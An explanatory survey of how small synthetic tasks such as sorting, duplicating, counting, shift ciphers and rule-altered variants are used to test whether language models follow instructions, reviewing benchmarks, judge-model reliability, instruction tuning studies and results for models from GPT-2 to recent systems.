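# Sorting, duplicating and counting: synthetic list and string tasks as tests of whether language models follow instructions

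## What these tasks are and why evaluators use them

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train most current models further to carry out instructions written in plain language, and evaluators need to measure how reliably they do it. One family of tests uses very small tasks on lists and strings (sequences of characters). These tasks are useful partly because they are trivial compared with the work people now give the models, so a lack of expertise is not a plausible explanation when a model gets one wrong.

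Sorting the letters of "banana" alphabetically gives "aaabnn", duplicating the string gives "bananabanana", and counting the bigram "an" (a bigram is two adjacent letters) gives 2. These tasks are fully specified, meaning that the instruction contains everything needed to find the one correct answer, apart from basic language, the alphabet and numbers. Such instructions need careful wording. "Duplicate it" could also mean doubling every letter ("bbaannaannaa"), so a usable version asks for the whole string twice in a row with nothing in between. The bigram "an" cannot overlap with itself, but "ana" can. "Banana" contains "ana" twice if overlapping occurrences count and once if they don't, so the instruction must specify whether to count them.

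Evaluators usually produce the questions with an instance generator, a program that creates random examples of a task together with their correct answers. For the bigram task, it picks a random length, draws that many letters, picks a pair of letters, counts how often the pair occurs and stores the count. If the generator starts from a recorded seed (a number that fixes the computer's random draws), anyone can rebuild the same test later. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) generates word-replacement tasks from three seeds and can reproduce each one byte for byte. Scoring is usually by exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the correct one. If the correct answer is "aaabnn", then "aabnn" and "hello" both score zero.

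### Little knowledge, fresh questions, adjustable length

In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan call tests "mechanical benchmarks" if they have synthetic input, a simple rule, an exact output and an unlimited supply of new instances. They contrast these with knowledge-based benchmarks, where a model may reach the right answer by reasoning, but also by recalling a memorised fact, using a task-specific shortcut, or having seen test questions or answers in its training data (contamination).

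Random strings all but rule out memorised answers. There are about 95 quadrillion strings of twelve letters, so a freshly drawn one has almost certainly never appeared in the training data next to its sorted form. "Banana" would be a poor test item because people have surely counted its letters in public before, so a model could have memorised the answer.

Prior practice is harder to rule out. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 generators with matching checkers, including one for spelling words backward, built mainly to train models. A model trained on such a library won't have seen a newly generated string, but it may have handled thousands like it. A high score would still show that the model can do the task, but it would show much less about how the model handles an unfamiliar kind of instruction.

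Evaluators can make these tasks harder by lengthening the input while keeping the rule the same. In the backward-spelling exercise, Stojanovski and colleagues started a small model on three-letter words and lengthened them whenever its performance over 20 training steps passed 70%. An evaluator can also lengthen the input until a model fails, then lengthen it further when newer models succeed. However, length doesn't measure only the number of steps in the task, because a longer string also gives the model more text to read.

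### Checking by program and checking by another model

A program can check a sorted string by sorting the original and comparing the result with the model's answer. A blog post has no such reference answer, so evaluators often ask a second language model, called a judge model, whether the post meets the instructions. The two methods give very different results on requirements that a program can verify.

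*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) attached between one and ten compatible requirements to each of 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about sleeping well. The requirements included using exactly two bullet points, writing at least 400 words, and using the letter m at least six times. An answer passed only if it met every requirement. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, judged the answers, which it also appears to have written.

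| Simultaneous instructions | Share of answers passed by the program | Share passed by the judge model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.574 | 0.815 |
| 10 | 0.213 | 0.657 |

Even if the judge passed every answer that deserved it, at ten instructions it must also have passed at least 56% of the answers that did not (0.444 of all answers, out of the 0.787 that failed). The judge's scores also understated the decline. Between five and ten instructions, the pass rate fell by 36 points when the program scored the answers, but by only 16 when the judge did. This is probably partly because most failing answers break only a few instructions. When GPT-4o had ten instructions to follow, it met 85% of them, an average of one or two violations per answer, and a judge that overlooks those violations passes the whole answer.

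*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested judges newer than GPT-4o, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 653 single requirements labelled by human annotators. Strong overall performance did not guarantee equally reliable detection of violated or partly met requirements. The annotators had marked 555 of the 653 as satisfied, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be 85% accurate without detecting a single failure. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, also points to a circularity in using a model as the judge, since the judge, like the model it is judging, struggles when there are many requirements.

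Judge models are still useful for some requirements. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.82 between a judge model and human experts on 250 responses, for requirements about meaning and about business or legal content. *The Stability Trap* (2026) recommends using code to check counts, structure and exact strings, and judge models to assess tone and comprehension. Code can fully check sorting, duplicating and counting tasks.

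Program checks can also go wrong because they have to find the answer inside the response. If a model writes "The sorted letters are aaabnn", a simple comparison with the correct string marks it wrong. Vasileva asked 15 models to put the answer between markers and scored only the text between them, or the whole response if the markers were missing. Twelve models used the markers at least 90% of the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 47% of its responses, so the scored text presumably included some of its working. A low score can therefore reflect failure at the task, failure to mark the answer as asked, or both.

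### One pass, and why a model may need to write things down

How hard a small task is for a language model depends partly on how the model computes. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are often pieces of words several letters long, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's list using information from the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one and appends it to the text. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. Developers set the number of layers when they design the model, so it is the same for a string of six letters or six thousand.

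A pass can therefore do many computations in parallel but few in sequence. In principle, this suits counting "an", because every position can check at the same time whether it completes an "an", and a later layer can add up the matches, however long the string is. A procedure in which each step needs the previous result is harder, because information can move only one layer at a time.

Models can get around the limit with chain of thought, which is intermediate text written before the answer. Each token the model writes starts another pass that can read everything written so far, so the text can store intermediate results. Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) formalize this idea for the transformer, the standard design of these models, in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without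 intermediate tokens, a transformer's depth limits how many steps it can do in sequence, and with T intermediate tokens it can do about T. The claim that some problems can't be solved without these sequential steps rests on widely held conjectures in complexity theory. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input's length makes transformers substantially more capable on sequential problems.

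He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured the effect on a task that is about as sequential as possible. An object has 60 possible orientations. The prompt gives a starting orientation, a list of rotations to apply in order, and a table of where each rotation leads from every orientation, and the model has to name the final orientation. The instructions are complete, and a patient person with a pencil would get it right. In a version with bare symbols, small transformers trained without a chain of thought kept track of about 8 steps with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. Transformers trained to write down the result after every step were right every time, up to the longest sequences tested (128 steps). Accuracy stayed at chance when models were trained to write down only every second result or fewer.

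On the version in words, the openly available model Qwen3-32B named the right orientation after four rotations in 62% of cases with its chain of thought. With no chain, or with meaningless filler of the same length in its place, it was right in at most 3% of cases, so its accuracy depended on the chain's content. Even with the chain, accuracy fell to 29% at eight rotations and was never above 7.5% with more than eight.

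Duplicating and sorting are somewhere in between, since the model writes the answer over many passes. To duplicate "banana", it only needs to look up the right letter on each pass. A count is a single short number, so a model that doesn't write a chain first must compute it in one pass. Even when one pass is enough in theory, the model may not learn how to do it in training. In a related task from He and colleagues, which a shallow computation can solve, trained models without a chain reached only 25% on the longest sequences.

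### Where the tasks come from

Researchers tested small neural networks on such tasks long before models could follow written instructions. In 2014, they tested the Neural Turing Machine, a network with an external memory, on copying sequences. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) compared 20,910 networks trained across 15 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks formal languages by the memory a machine needs to process them, from a fixed set of internal states up through a stack to a tape that the machine can read anywhere. Two of the tasks near the top were duplicating a string (aaba becomes aabaaaba) and bucket sort, which puts symbols from a small alphabet in order. The networks were trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500. On duplication, the transformer got 52.8% of the symbols right, where guessing gives 50%,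 while a network with a tape-like memory got 100%. On sorting, the transformer got 91.9% and an older design, the LSTM, got 99.3%, where guessing gives 20%. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the transformer's way of marking positions fails on strings longer than those in training, which would hurt duplication but hardly affect sorting, because sorting depends only on how many times each symbol appears. These transformers produced the whole output at once instead of token by token, so the scores are weak evidence of how a large language model would duplicate a string. More recently, *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 small tasks, including copying, counting and sorting by frequency, to compare designs for the layers of language models.

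### What a correct answer requires

Delétang's networks were trained on thousands of examples of each task, whereas a language model gets a sentence or two of instruction. To answer correctly, the model has to read the symbols, understand the instruction, choose a method that works, and carry it out without error.

Different mistakes can produce the same wrong answer, and exact-match scoring gives them all zero. For example, a model that answers that "an" occurs 3 times in "banana" may have misread the string, since it may receive "banana" as one or two tokens instead of six letters. It may have misunderstood the instruction and counted the letter a, which does occur three times. It may have used a bad method, guessing a plausible small number without going through the string. Or it may have gone through the string pair by pair and counted one "an" twice.

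Sometimes the error suggests its own cause. "nnbaaa" has all the right letters in reverse alphabetical order, so the model probably misunderstood the instruction rather than misread the letters. Usually, though, an evaluator has to change the task and see how the score changes. Putting spaces between the letters makes them easier to read. Writing the whole procedure into the prompt, as *PROCBENCH* (Fujisawa, Nobe and colleagues, 2024) does, means the model doesn't have to choose a method. Shorter strings leave less room for slips. Each change can also affect something else. For example, a written procedure gives the model more instructions to understand.

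A correct answer doesn't always show that a model followed the instruction. Most bigrams occur once or not at all in a six-letter string, so a model can often guess the count correctly, though it is very unlikely to sort thirty random letters by luck. A model can also return the sorted string "aaabnn" because people usually ask for sorting when they provide jumbled letters. Evaluators can check for this by asking for reverse order, since a model that still returns "aaabnn" is not using the instruction.

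## The Turking Test: does the model use the instruction at all?

Asking for reverse order is one case of a more general test, in which the evaluator keeps the input fixed, changes the instruction, and compares the outputs. If a model follows instructions, its output must change in the way the new instruction specifies. This is a minimal requirement, since a model can meet it on one list and still make mistakes on most others.

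A model could be given the list "kiwi, apple, pear, fig" with one of three instructions: sort it alphabetically ("apple, fig, kiwi, pear"), reverse it ("fig, pear, apple, kiwi"), or repeat it unchanged. A model that does the same thing to the list whatever the instruction gets at most one of these right, so testing any two of the instructions is enough to detect it. Whether two instructions also detect a subtler shortcut depends on which two are tested.

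| Pair of instructions | A shortcut that fails | A shortcut that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sort, repeat | Sorting every list, or copying every list | Sorting whenever the instruction asks for a new order |
| Sort, reverse | Sorting whenever the instruction asks for a new order | Sorting unless the instruction mentions reversing |
| Reverse, repeat | Treating the list as an unordered set of items | Reversing whenever the instruction asks for a new order |

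If the list is already in alphabetical order, sorting and repeating it give the same answer, so the pair can't show whether the model used the instruction. Sorted lists are still useful as a control in other experiments.

Exact match is too strict for testing whether a model uses the instruction at all. A model that answers the request to reverse the list with "fig, pear, kiwi" has dropped an item, but it has clearly responded to the instruction. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) therefore reports instructional accuracy alongside exact match. Instructional accuracy accepts any answer of the kind the instruction asks for, even a wrong one.

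### GPT-2 and the nth word

In 2020 it was an open question whether language models used instructions at all. *The Turking Test* (Efrat and Levy, 2020) examined this with GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that OpenAI had trained only to continue text. The test's name comes from "turkers", people who do small paid jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, because some of the tasks were jobs that turkers had done, such as writing questions about a paragraph. In the simplest tasks, the model had to give the nth word or character of a sentence, with n up to 20 for words and 40 for characters.

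Efrat and Levy ran both tasks on 832 sentences, using the best of several wordings they had tried on a small sample. They scored leniently, accepting any output that began with the right answer or with an introductory phrase followed by the right answer. GPT-2 still got only 2.0% of the words and 1.3% of the characters right. Always answering "the" would have scored 6.4% on words, and always answering "e" would have scored 13.8% on characters.

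GPT-2 repeated the sentence or the whole prompt in 46% of its outputs when asked for a word and 59% when asked for a character. Repetition is a different kind of error from a miscount. A model that miscounted while looking for the fourth word would return the third or the fifth, whereas the whole sentence isn't close to a correct answer for any n. But repeating the sentence is a plausible continuation of the text, since a worksheet might ask several questions about the same sentence and print it each time. Once a passage has appeared twice, a third appearance becomes even more likely.

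The writing tasks gave similar results. When the prompt gave highlights of a news story and asked for questions about them, 24% of the outputs that Efrat and Levy examined added more highlights instead. In a task about photo captions, 19% continued the instructions. The news prompt also ruled out "why" questions and some "how" questions, but 49% of the outputs contained at least one such question.

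Part of the repetition may come from Efrat and Levy's choice to always take the most probable next token, which tends to produce loops. They also tried sampling from the likelier tokens, which usually reduces repetition, but accuracy was even lower, so the loops weren't preventing correct answers. A larger gap in the evidence is that about half of the word outputs were wrong without any repetition. Some of those may have been miscounts, and some of the character errors may have come from misreading letters inside tokens. The low accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 ignored the instruction, and the repetition is better evidence.

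### What instruction tuning teaches

Developers addressed this problem mainly with instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses. Tuned models did much better on tasks they had not been trained on, and many researchers concluded that the models had learned to follow instructions. Kung and Peng (2023) tested that conclusion in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* by altering the instructions during training.

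They used a collection of more than 800 tasks, each with a written definition and worked examples, and trained a model with 770 million parameters. In one experiment, they cut each definition down to the list of allowed answers. One task asked which of two middle sentences makes a story implausible, with 1 or 2 as the answer. Its simplified definition read only "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks with open-ended answers, they deleted the definition. In another experiment, they kept the definition but trained the model with misleading examples, which had the right kind of answer but the wrong content.

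Models trained and tested with simplified definitions scored almost as well as models given full definitions. Misleading examples worked about as well as correct ones when the model trained on 50 or fewer items per task, but correct examples gave a slight advantage at 200 items.

Kung and Peng then compared the tuned model with random guessing among the allowed answers, using only the tasks that have a fixed set of answers.

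| | Answers in an allowed form | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 27% | 12.8% |
| After tuning on one item per task | 97% | 43% |
| Random guessing | 100% | 42.6% |

Among answers in an allowed form, about 47% were correct before tuning and about 44% after it, so with this little training the whole gain came from the format. The model had learned to give one of the allowed answers, but it chose among them no better than chance. With the fruit list, such a model would have learned to answer with the same four fruits, but not which order each instruction calls for. With 200 items per task, accuracy rose to 52%, so more training did teach the model something beyond the format.

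The experiment with simplified definitions is weaker evidence than it first seems, because those prompts also contained two correct examples. A model could work out the task from the examples without the definition and still be using the prompt. When Kung and Peng put misleading examples in the prompt at test time, scores fell, so the models were using the examples.

The study is also limited in scope. Its largest models had 7 billion parameters, and most of its experiments changed the training, which doesn't directly show whether a finished model uses the instruction in its prompt. Kung and Peng did check this for Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already tuned on varied instructions. When they removed the definition but kept one example in the prompt, Alpaca's score on open-ended tasks, which measures overlap with a reference answer, fell from 44.4 to 34.8,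 so the model was using the definition to some extent.

Kung and Peng also left open whether models learn to connect instructions with responses before any instruction tuning. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) found evidence that they do. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 1,030 good responses with the instructions removed. A judge model preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a normally tuned version 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. Llama 2 with no tuning won only 2.4% of its comparisons with the normally tuned version. Yet the untuned model gave the right response a higher probability than a response to another instruction in 80.4% of cases, slightly more often than the tuned model did (77.4%).

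Learning what an answer looks like may therefore be enough to bring out a link between instruction and response that the model already had. GPT-2's repetitions also don't prove that it had no information about what the instruction asked for. But Llama 2 is newer and almost five times as large, so GPT-2 may well have lacked that information.

### The same test on current models

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, ran the fixed-input test on openly available Qwen3.5 models of five sizes. They asked each question twice, once with the normal instruction and once with a changed instruction to choose a wrong option, give the opposite sentiment, or return twice the correct number. Their failure rate is the share of a model's correct answers under the normal instruction that it repeated under the changed one.

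| Parameters | Reading questions answered correctly | Failure rate, reading | Failure rate, film reviews | Failure rate, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.2% | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 81.1% | 98.0% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 90.6% | 80.7% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 92.8% | 25.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 95.0% | 4.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

The smallest models could do the reading task but almost never changed their answer when the instruction changed, while the largest nearly always did. For models in between, the results depended a lot on how the instruction was worded. The 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across three versions of the changed instruction for film reviews.

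The columns aren't directly comparable. Picking at random would give a failure rate of 25% on the reading questions, which have four options, and 50% on the reviews. In arithmetic, any number other than the original answer counts as a success, so a low rate doesn't mean the model doubled correctly. The two smallest models originally answered fewer than 10% of the arithmetic questions correctly, so each of their arithmetic rates is based on fewer than 20 questions. All the models answered without a chain of thought, and they might do better if they could write out the original answer first.

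Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, made a similar comparison inside 16 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They put the same word into a question, such as what its last letter is, and into a sentence with no question. Then they used a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's internal activity, to test whether the last letter could be read from the activity at the end of the prompt. The question made the letter easier to read, and this effect was larger in larger models. A probe can't establish that the model uses that information, but the result suggests that the question changes the model's computation as well as its final wording. When the prompt was an unfinished sentence with no worked examples, the larger models still tended to continue the sentence instead of giving the letter.

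### What is left of the question

Instructions almost certainly affect the output of large current models. It is less clear how reliably the output matches the instruction, particularly when the instruction is unfamiliar or conflicts with patterns learned in training.

Many developers report scores on IFEval, a test with 25 kinds of program-checked requirement, such as a minimum number of words. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested unfamiliar requirements with IFBench, which has 58 new kinds, including copying parts of the prompt and manipulating characters. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench, and leading models such as GPT-4.1 stayed below 50% on IFBench. This resembles Kung and Peng's finding, since training seems to have taught the models particular kinds of requirement more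 than how to follow a new one. Part of the gap arises because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose hard requirements. Scores have since risen a lot, and Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* lists 83.3% for the best model, Grok 4.3. However, IFBench is public, so developers may have trained on similar requirements.

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tested whether models follow instructions that go against their training habits, such as requests for code without comments or for deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the English questions, with 75.7%, and GPT-5 scored 73.7%. On the requests for wrong answers, scores ran from 0% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94% for o3-mini, so models that could all answer correctly differed widely in whether they would give wrong answers on request. Changing the rules of a familiar task similarly requires a model to go against its training habits.

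Rewording can also cause failures. Kutomanov's review of earlier work describes a version of IFEval that gives credit only if a model handles several close variants of the same task, and reports that GPT-5, the most robust model in that test, lost 18.3% of its score. A model that makes occasional random errors would lose some of its score under this rule even if wording had no effect, because it has more chances to make one.

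A model can also respond to the instruction and fail to carry it out. In the nearest recent equivalent of the nth-character task, *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) gave open models of up to 32 billion parameters a document of 200 to 500 words and asked for the text between two character positions. The best model was right 6.75% of the time, which looks not much better than GPT-2. But most of the larger models scored at least 90% on short strings when asked to count the characters, look for a letter or check for a palindrome, which they couldn't have done while ignoring the instruction. The hard part is probably counting through about two thousand characters or more that the model receives as multi-letter tokens.

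Even copying a string unchanged becomes hard when the string is long. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026), every model's accuracy fell as strings made up of two different symbols grew from 128 to about 4,000 symbols long, and strings full of repeated passages were especially hard to copy. A copy with one wrong symbol in 4,000 counts as a failure, although a model that got the other 3,999 right must have used the instruction.

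## Familiar tasks with the rule or the content changed

A model can't recite memorised answers to freshly generated questions, but it may have been trained on the same type of task. *SETLEXSEM CHALLENGE* (Akhbari, Gawali and Dronen, 2024) distinguishes dataset leakage, where the test questions got into the training data, from task leakage, where developers trained the model on similar tasks. Sorting a new random string is still a familiar task, and the model may have picked up habits that only suit alphabetical order.

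Evaluators use altered variants of familiar tasks to test whether a skill extends beyond the practised type. Each variant changes one rule or one irrelevant feature, so that the memorised answer or habit no longer fits. Asking for reverse alphabetical order changes the rule, while asking a model to count chemicals instead of cities changes only the content. If a model follows the stated rule, its accuracy should not depend on how common the rule, the input or the answer is in training text. A large drop in accuracy on the altered variant suggests that the model was relying on something specific to the familiar task.

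### Are the two versions equally hard?

This reasoning works only if the two versions are equally hard apart from their familiarity. Shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, are a good example to check. A shift of 1 turns "cab" into "dbc", and decoding moves each letter back. According to *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), every shift requires the same abilities.

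Evaluators like to compare a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, which people often use online to hide spoilers, with the rare shift of 12. The two also differ in another way. The alphabet has 26 letters, so moving 13 places forward gives the same letter as moving 13 places back. A model that goes in the wrong direction therefore still decodes a shift of 13 correctly, but decodes a shift of 12 incorrectly.

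*Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested shift ciphers with all 25 possible shifts. GPT-4 decoded at least 50% of messages with each of the three shifts most common in web text (1, 3 and 13), and fewer than 3% with any other shift. Unequal difficulty can't plausibly explain the gap between shifts of 3 and 2, because a shift of 2 should be slightly easier if anything.

The premise is much more doubtful for letter-string puzzles, which show how one string changes into another ("abcd" becomes "abce") and ask for the same change to a different string. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, gave GPT-3 puzzles based on a shuffled alphabet. They argued that a model capable of analogical reasoning should do about as well with any alphabet, but GPT-3 did worse with the shuffled one. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical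 reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet also requires the model to find each letter's position by counting along a printed list. GPT-4 did about as well as human participants when it could write and run code, which it used only to look up positions, and significantly worse without code.

Some of GPT-4's gain with code may come from the chain of thought, because GPT-4 with code usually wrote out its reasoning first, while the prompt without code told it to give only the answer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) also objects that counting letter positions violates the spirit of the puzzles, which were meant to test general analogical reasoning.

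Whether two versions of a task are equally hard can also depend on the method used to solve them. *Reasoning or Reciting* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) discusses recalling a note from a well-known melody in an unusual key. Someone who remembers the melody as steps within a scale finds every key about equally easy. Someone who remembers it in C major has to recall the note and then convert it. They need the extra step only because they rely on the familiar version, so the added difficulty is itself some evidence of the reliance the test is meant to detect.

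### Common rules and likely answers

McCoy and colleagues gave 11 tasks to five models (Claude 3, Gemini 1.0, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4). They expected that training to predict the next word would affect the models' answers even on tasks with only one correct answer. Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well an output fits the input under the rule, and the second measures how likely the output is as text. For a cipher, the first factor should be zero for every wrong answer, so the second shouldn't matter. But a model that is slightly uncertain will give some wrong answers a small positive value. Suppose it gives the right sentence a fit of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. If the wrong sentence is 20 times as likely as text, the products are in the ratio 0.9 to 2, so the wrong sentence scores higher.

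McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences, replaced one word in each with an unlikely one, and encoded them with a 13-letter shift for the models to decode. In one sentence, names were "chanted" for security reasons, but GPT-4 wrote "changed". Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

The probability of the answer had a large effect even when the rule was the same. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but 53% when it was an unlikely one. For decoding text in which each letter had been shifted by 13 places, the scores were 51% and 13%. For swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, they were 83% and 2%. The likely answers were sentences from a news site. McCoy and colleagues made the unlikely ones by substituting improbable words and shuffling the result.

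On most tasks, the models did about as well with unlikely inputs as with likely ones. This makes sense if they can apply what they have learned to new inputs but default to likely text whenever their confidence in the answer is low.

Counting showed a similar pattern. On lists of 1 to 100 words, accuracy often jumped at multiples of 10, which are more common in text than their neighbours. For GPT-4, accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the correct number is (0.84) than with its size (0.70). Occasional slips in a counting procedure would make accuracy fall as lists grew, but they wouldn't make it recover at 30 and drop again at 31, as guessing round numbers would.

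The models also did better when the rule was more common. McCoy and colleagues estimate that alphabetical sorting is about 150 times as common in web text as reverse alphabetical sorting, and all five models were better at sorting lists of 10 to 20 words alphabetically than in reverse. All five were also better at making acronyms from first letters than from second letters. These pairs are less well matched in difficulty than the ciphers. A model may sort in reverse by first sorting alphabetically and then reversing the list, which adds a step. Second letters may also be harder to identify within a token, although the models did well on a separate spelling test.

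McCoy and colleagues claim only that the rare versions are harder for the models, not that the models can't do them. Most of their prompts simply asked for the answer. When they had GPT-4 work through the ciphers step by step, its scores rose substantially, but both effects remained.

### Do reasoning models close the gap?

A follow-up by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on the cipher still depended on how probable the answer was, ranging from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The model was far more accurate than GPT-4 overall, but its gap was about as wide.

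Rule frequency still affected o1's performance, but the effect could be hidden when the task was easy. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, which left no room for a difference to show. McCoy and colleagues made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", so that the first letter no longer helps. On these lists, o1 was substantially better at alphabetical than at reverse order. Similarly, a shift of 13 was easier than a shift of 12 when the message was a less likely sentence, but not when it was a likely one.

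OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users but reported its length in tokens, which gave another measure of difficulty. On acronyms and ciphers, o1 used far more tokens for the rare version of the task, even though its accuracy was almost the same as on the common one. Token counts were similar for the other three pairs of tasks. Models have improved a lot since o1-preview, and evaluators would probably need still harder examples to find a gap in current models.

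Later work on shift ciphers suggests that models struggle partly with applying a general method, and that a better prompt can help. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which presents a way to generate instructions automatically, cites earlier results in which GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well on shifts of 1, 3 and 13 but worse on others. The generated instructions helped more on the less common shifts, possibly because they explained what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet. They also helped weaker reasoning models such as o3-mini at its low setting, but GPT-4o got worse on a shift of 10.

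### Eleven tasks under altered rules

Wu and colleagues applied the same logic to 11 tasks, most of them further from lists and strings, and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. A model might fail an altered task because it ignored the new rule and followed the usual one, which is the failure that the fixed-input test detects. To guard against this, they added a comprehension check, a much simpler question that has different answers under the two rules. For addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, the model has to say which number comes after a given one.

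The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on five of the tasks when the prompt asked it to think step by step.

| Task | What changed | Familiar version | Altered version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting a program's output | Positions in a list start at 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
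| Completing a set in the card game SET | The rule for one attribute is inverted | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Drawing logical conclusions | The premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

The other six tasks were writing programs, finding the subject and verb in reordered English sentences, placing objects by compass direction, drawing, fingering chords, and recalling notes from melodies. GPT-4 did worse on the altered version of every task. It scored 53.6% on the altered chess task, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, even though it could say where the pieces started.

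GPT-4 adds more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, and familiarity explains this much better than difficulty does. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 9 could be considered harder than base 10, because its sums have more digits on average. By that measure base 8 is harder still, but when GPT-4 answered without a chain of thought, it got 82.3% of sums right in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. It also scored 63.0% in base 16 and 38.4% in base 11, although base 16 needs six extra digit symbols and base 11 needs only one.

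However, scores on the altered tasks were usually well above chance. Models that did better on the familiar version of a task mostly did better on the altered version too. Changes that made the familiar version harder, such as adding digits to the numbers, usually lowered both scores. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, and that scores on ordinary tests still give some indication of performance under altered rules.

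The correlation is limited evidence of a general procedure, because it could also arise if a model converts each problem to the familiar version, solves it and converts the answer back. The correlation also had exceptions. When the prompt rotated the compass by 180 degrees, GPT-4's accuracy at placing objects fell from 98% to 9%, while PaLM-2's rose from 84% to 91%.

On the addition task, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% with two-digit numbers to 83.4% with four-digit numbers in base 10, and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues attribute the slower decline in base 10 to memorisation. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-4 is more likely to have memorised sums of single digits or short groups of digits than whole answers. Adding 16 worked examples to the prompt raised its two-digit accuracy in base 9 to 88.4%. A model that could only recite base-10 sums would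 be unlikely to improve that much, though some of the gap between the two bases remained.

Even altered variants closely resemble familiar tasks. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, instead drew the rules at random. Each rule reads a string one letter at a time, tracks which of three states it is in, and outputs 0 or 1 after each letter. The model is given the outputs for the first 29 letters of a string and predicts the 30th output. GPT-5 got 83.6% right, while a simple program that looked for earlier occurrences of the last few symbols got 91.1%. When the prompt explained the kind of rule, GPT-5 reached 96.7%, about as accurate as checking every possible rule. On a second task, completing strings so that they obey the rule, GPT-5 scored below the simple program even with an explanation. These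 tasks require the model to discover a rule, so they don't directly measure how well it follows a stated one.

### Changing only what the model counts

In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) kept the rule the same and changed the items. They gave models lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or symbols, and asked how many items there were. Vertical bars separated the items, every item counted toward the total, and none appeared twice. The lists ranged from about ten items to more than 600.

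Their main measure is the gap in accuracy between the kinds of item a model handles best and worst. They also measured this gap after naming the separator in the prompt, and after marking the start and end of each item with tags.

| Model | Gap, plain list | Gap, separator named | Gap, items tagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 points | 40.0 points | 41.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.7 points | 23.7 points | 25.0 points |
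| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.7 points | 8.7 points | 2.5 points |
| Kimi K2 | 6.3 points | 12.5 points | 7.5 points |

Only o3 therefore shows the headline variation of over 40%. The two smallest gaps may be noise. Each model answered 80 questions per kind of item, and if its true accuracy were 50% for all six kinds, chance alone could produce an average gap of up to about 14 points. The gaps for o3 and Claude are too large to be due to chance, and neither control reduced them.

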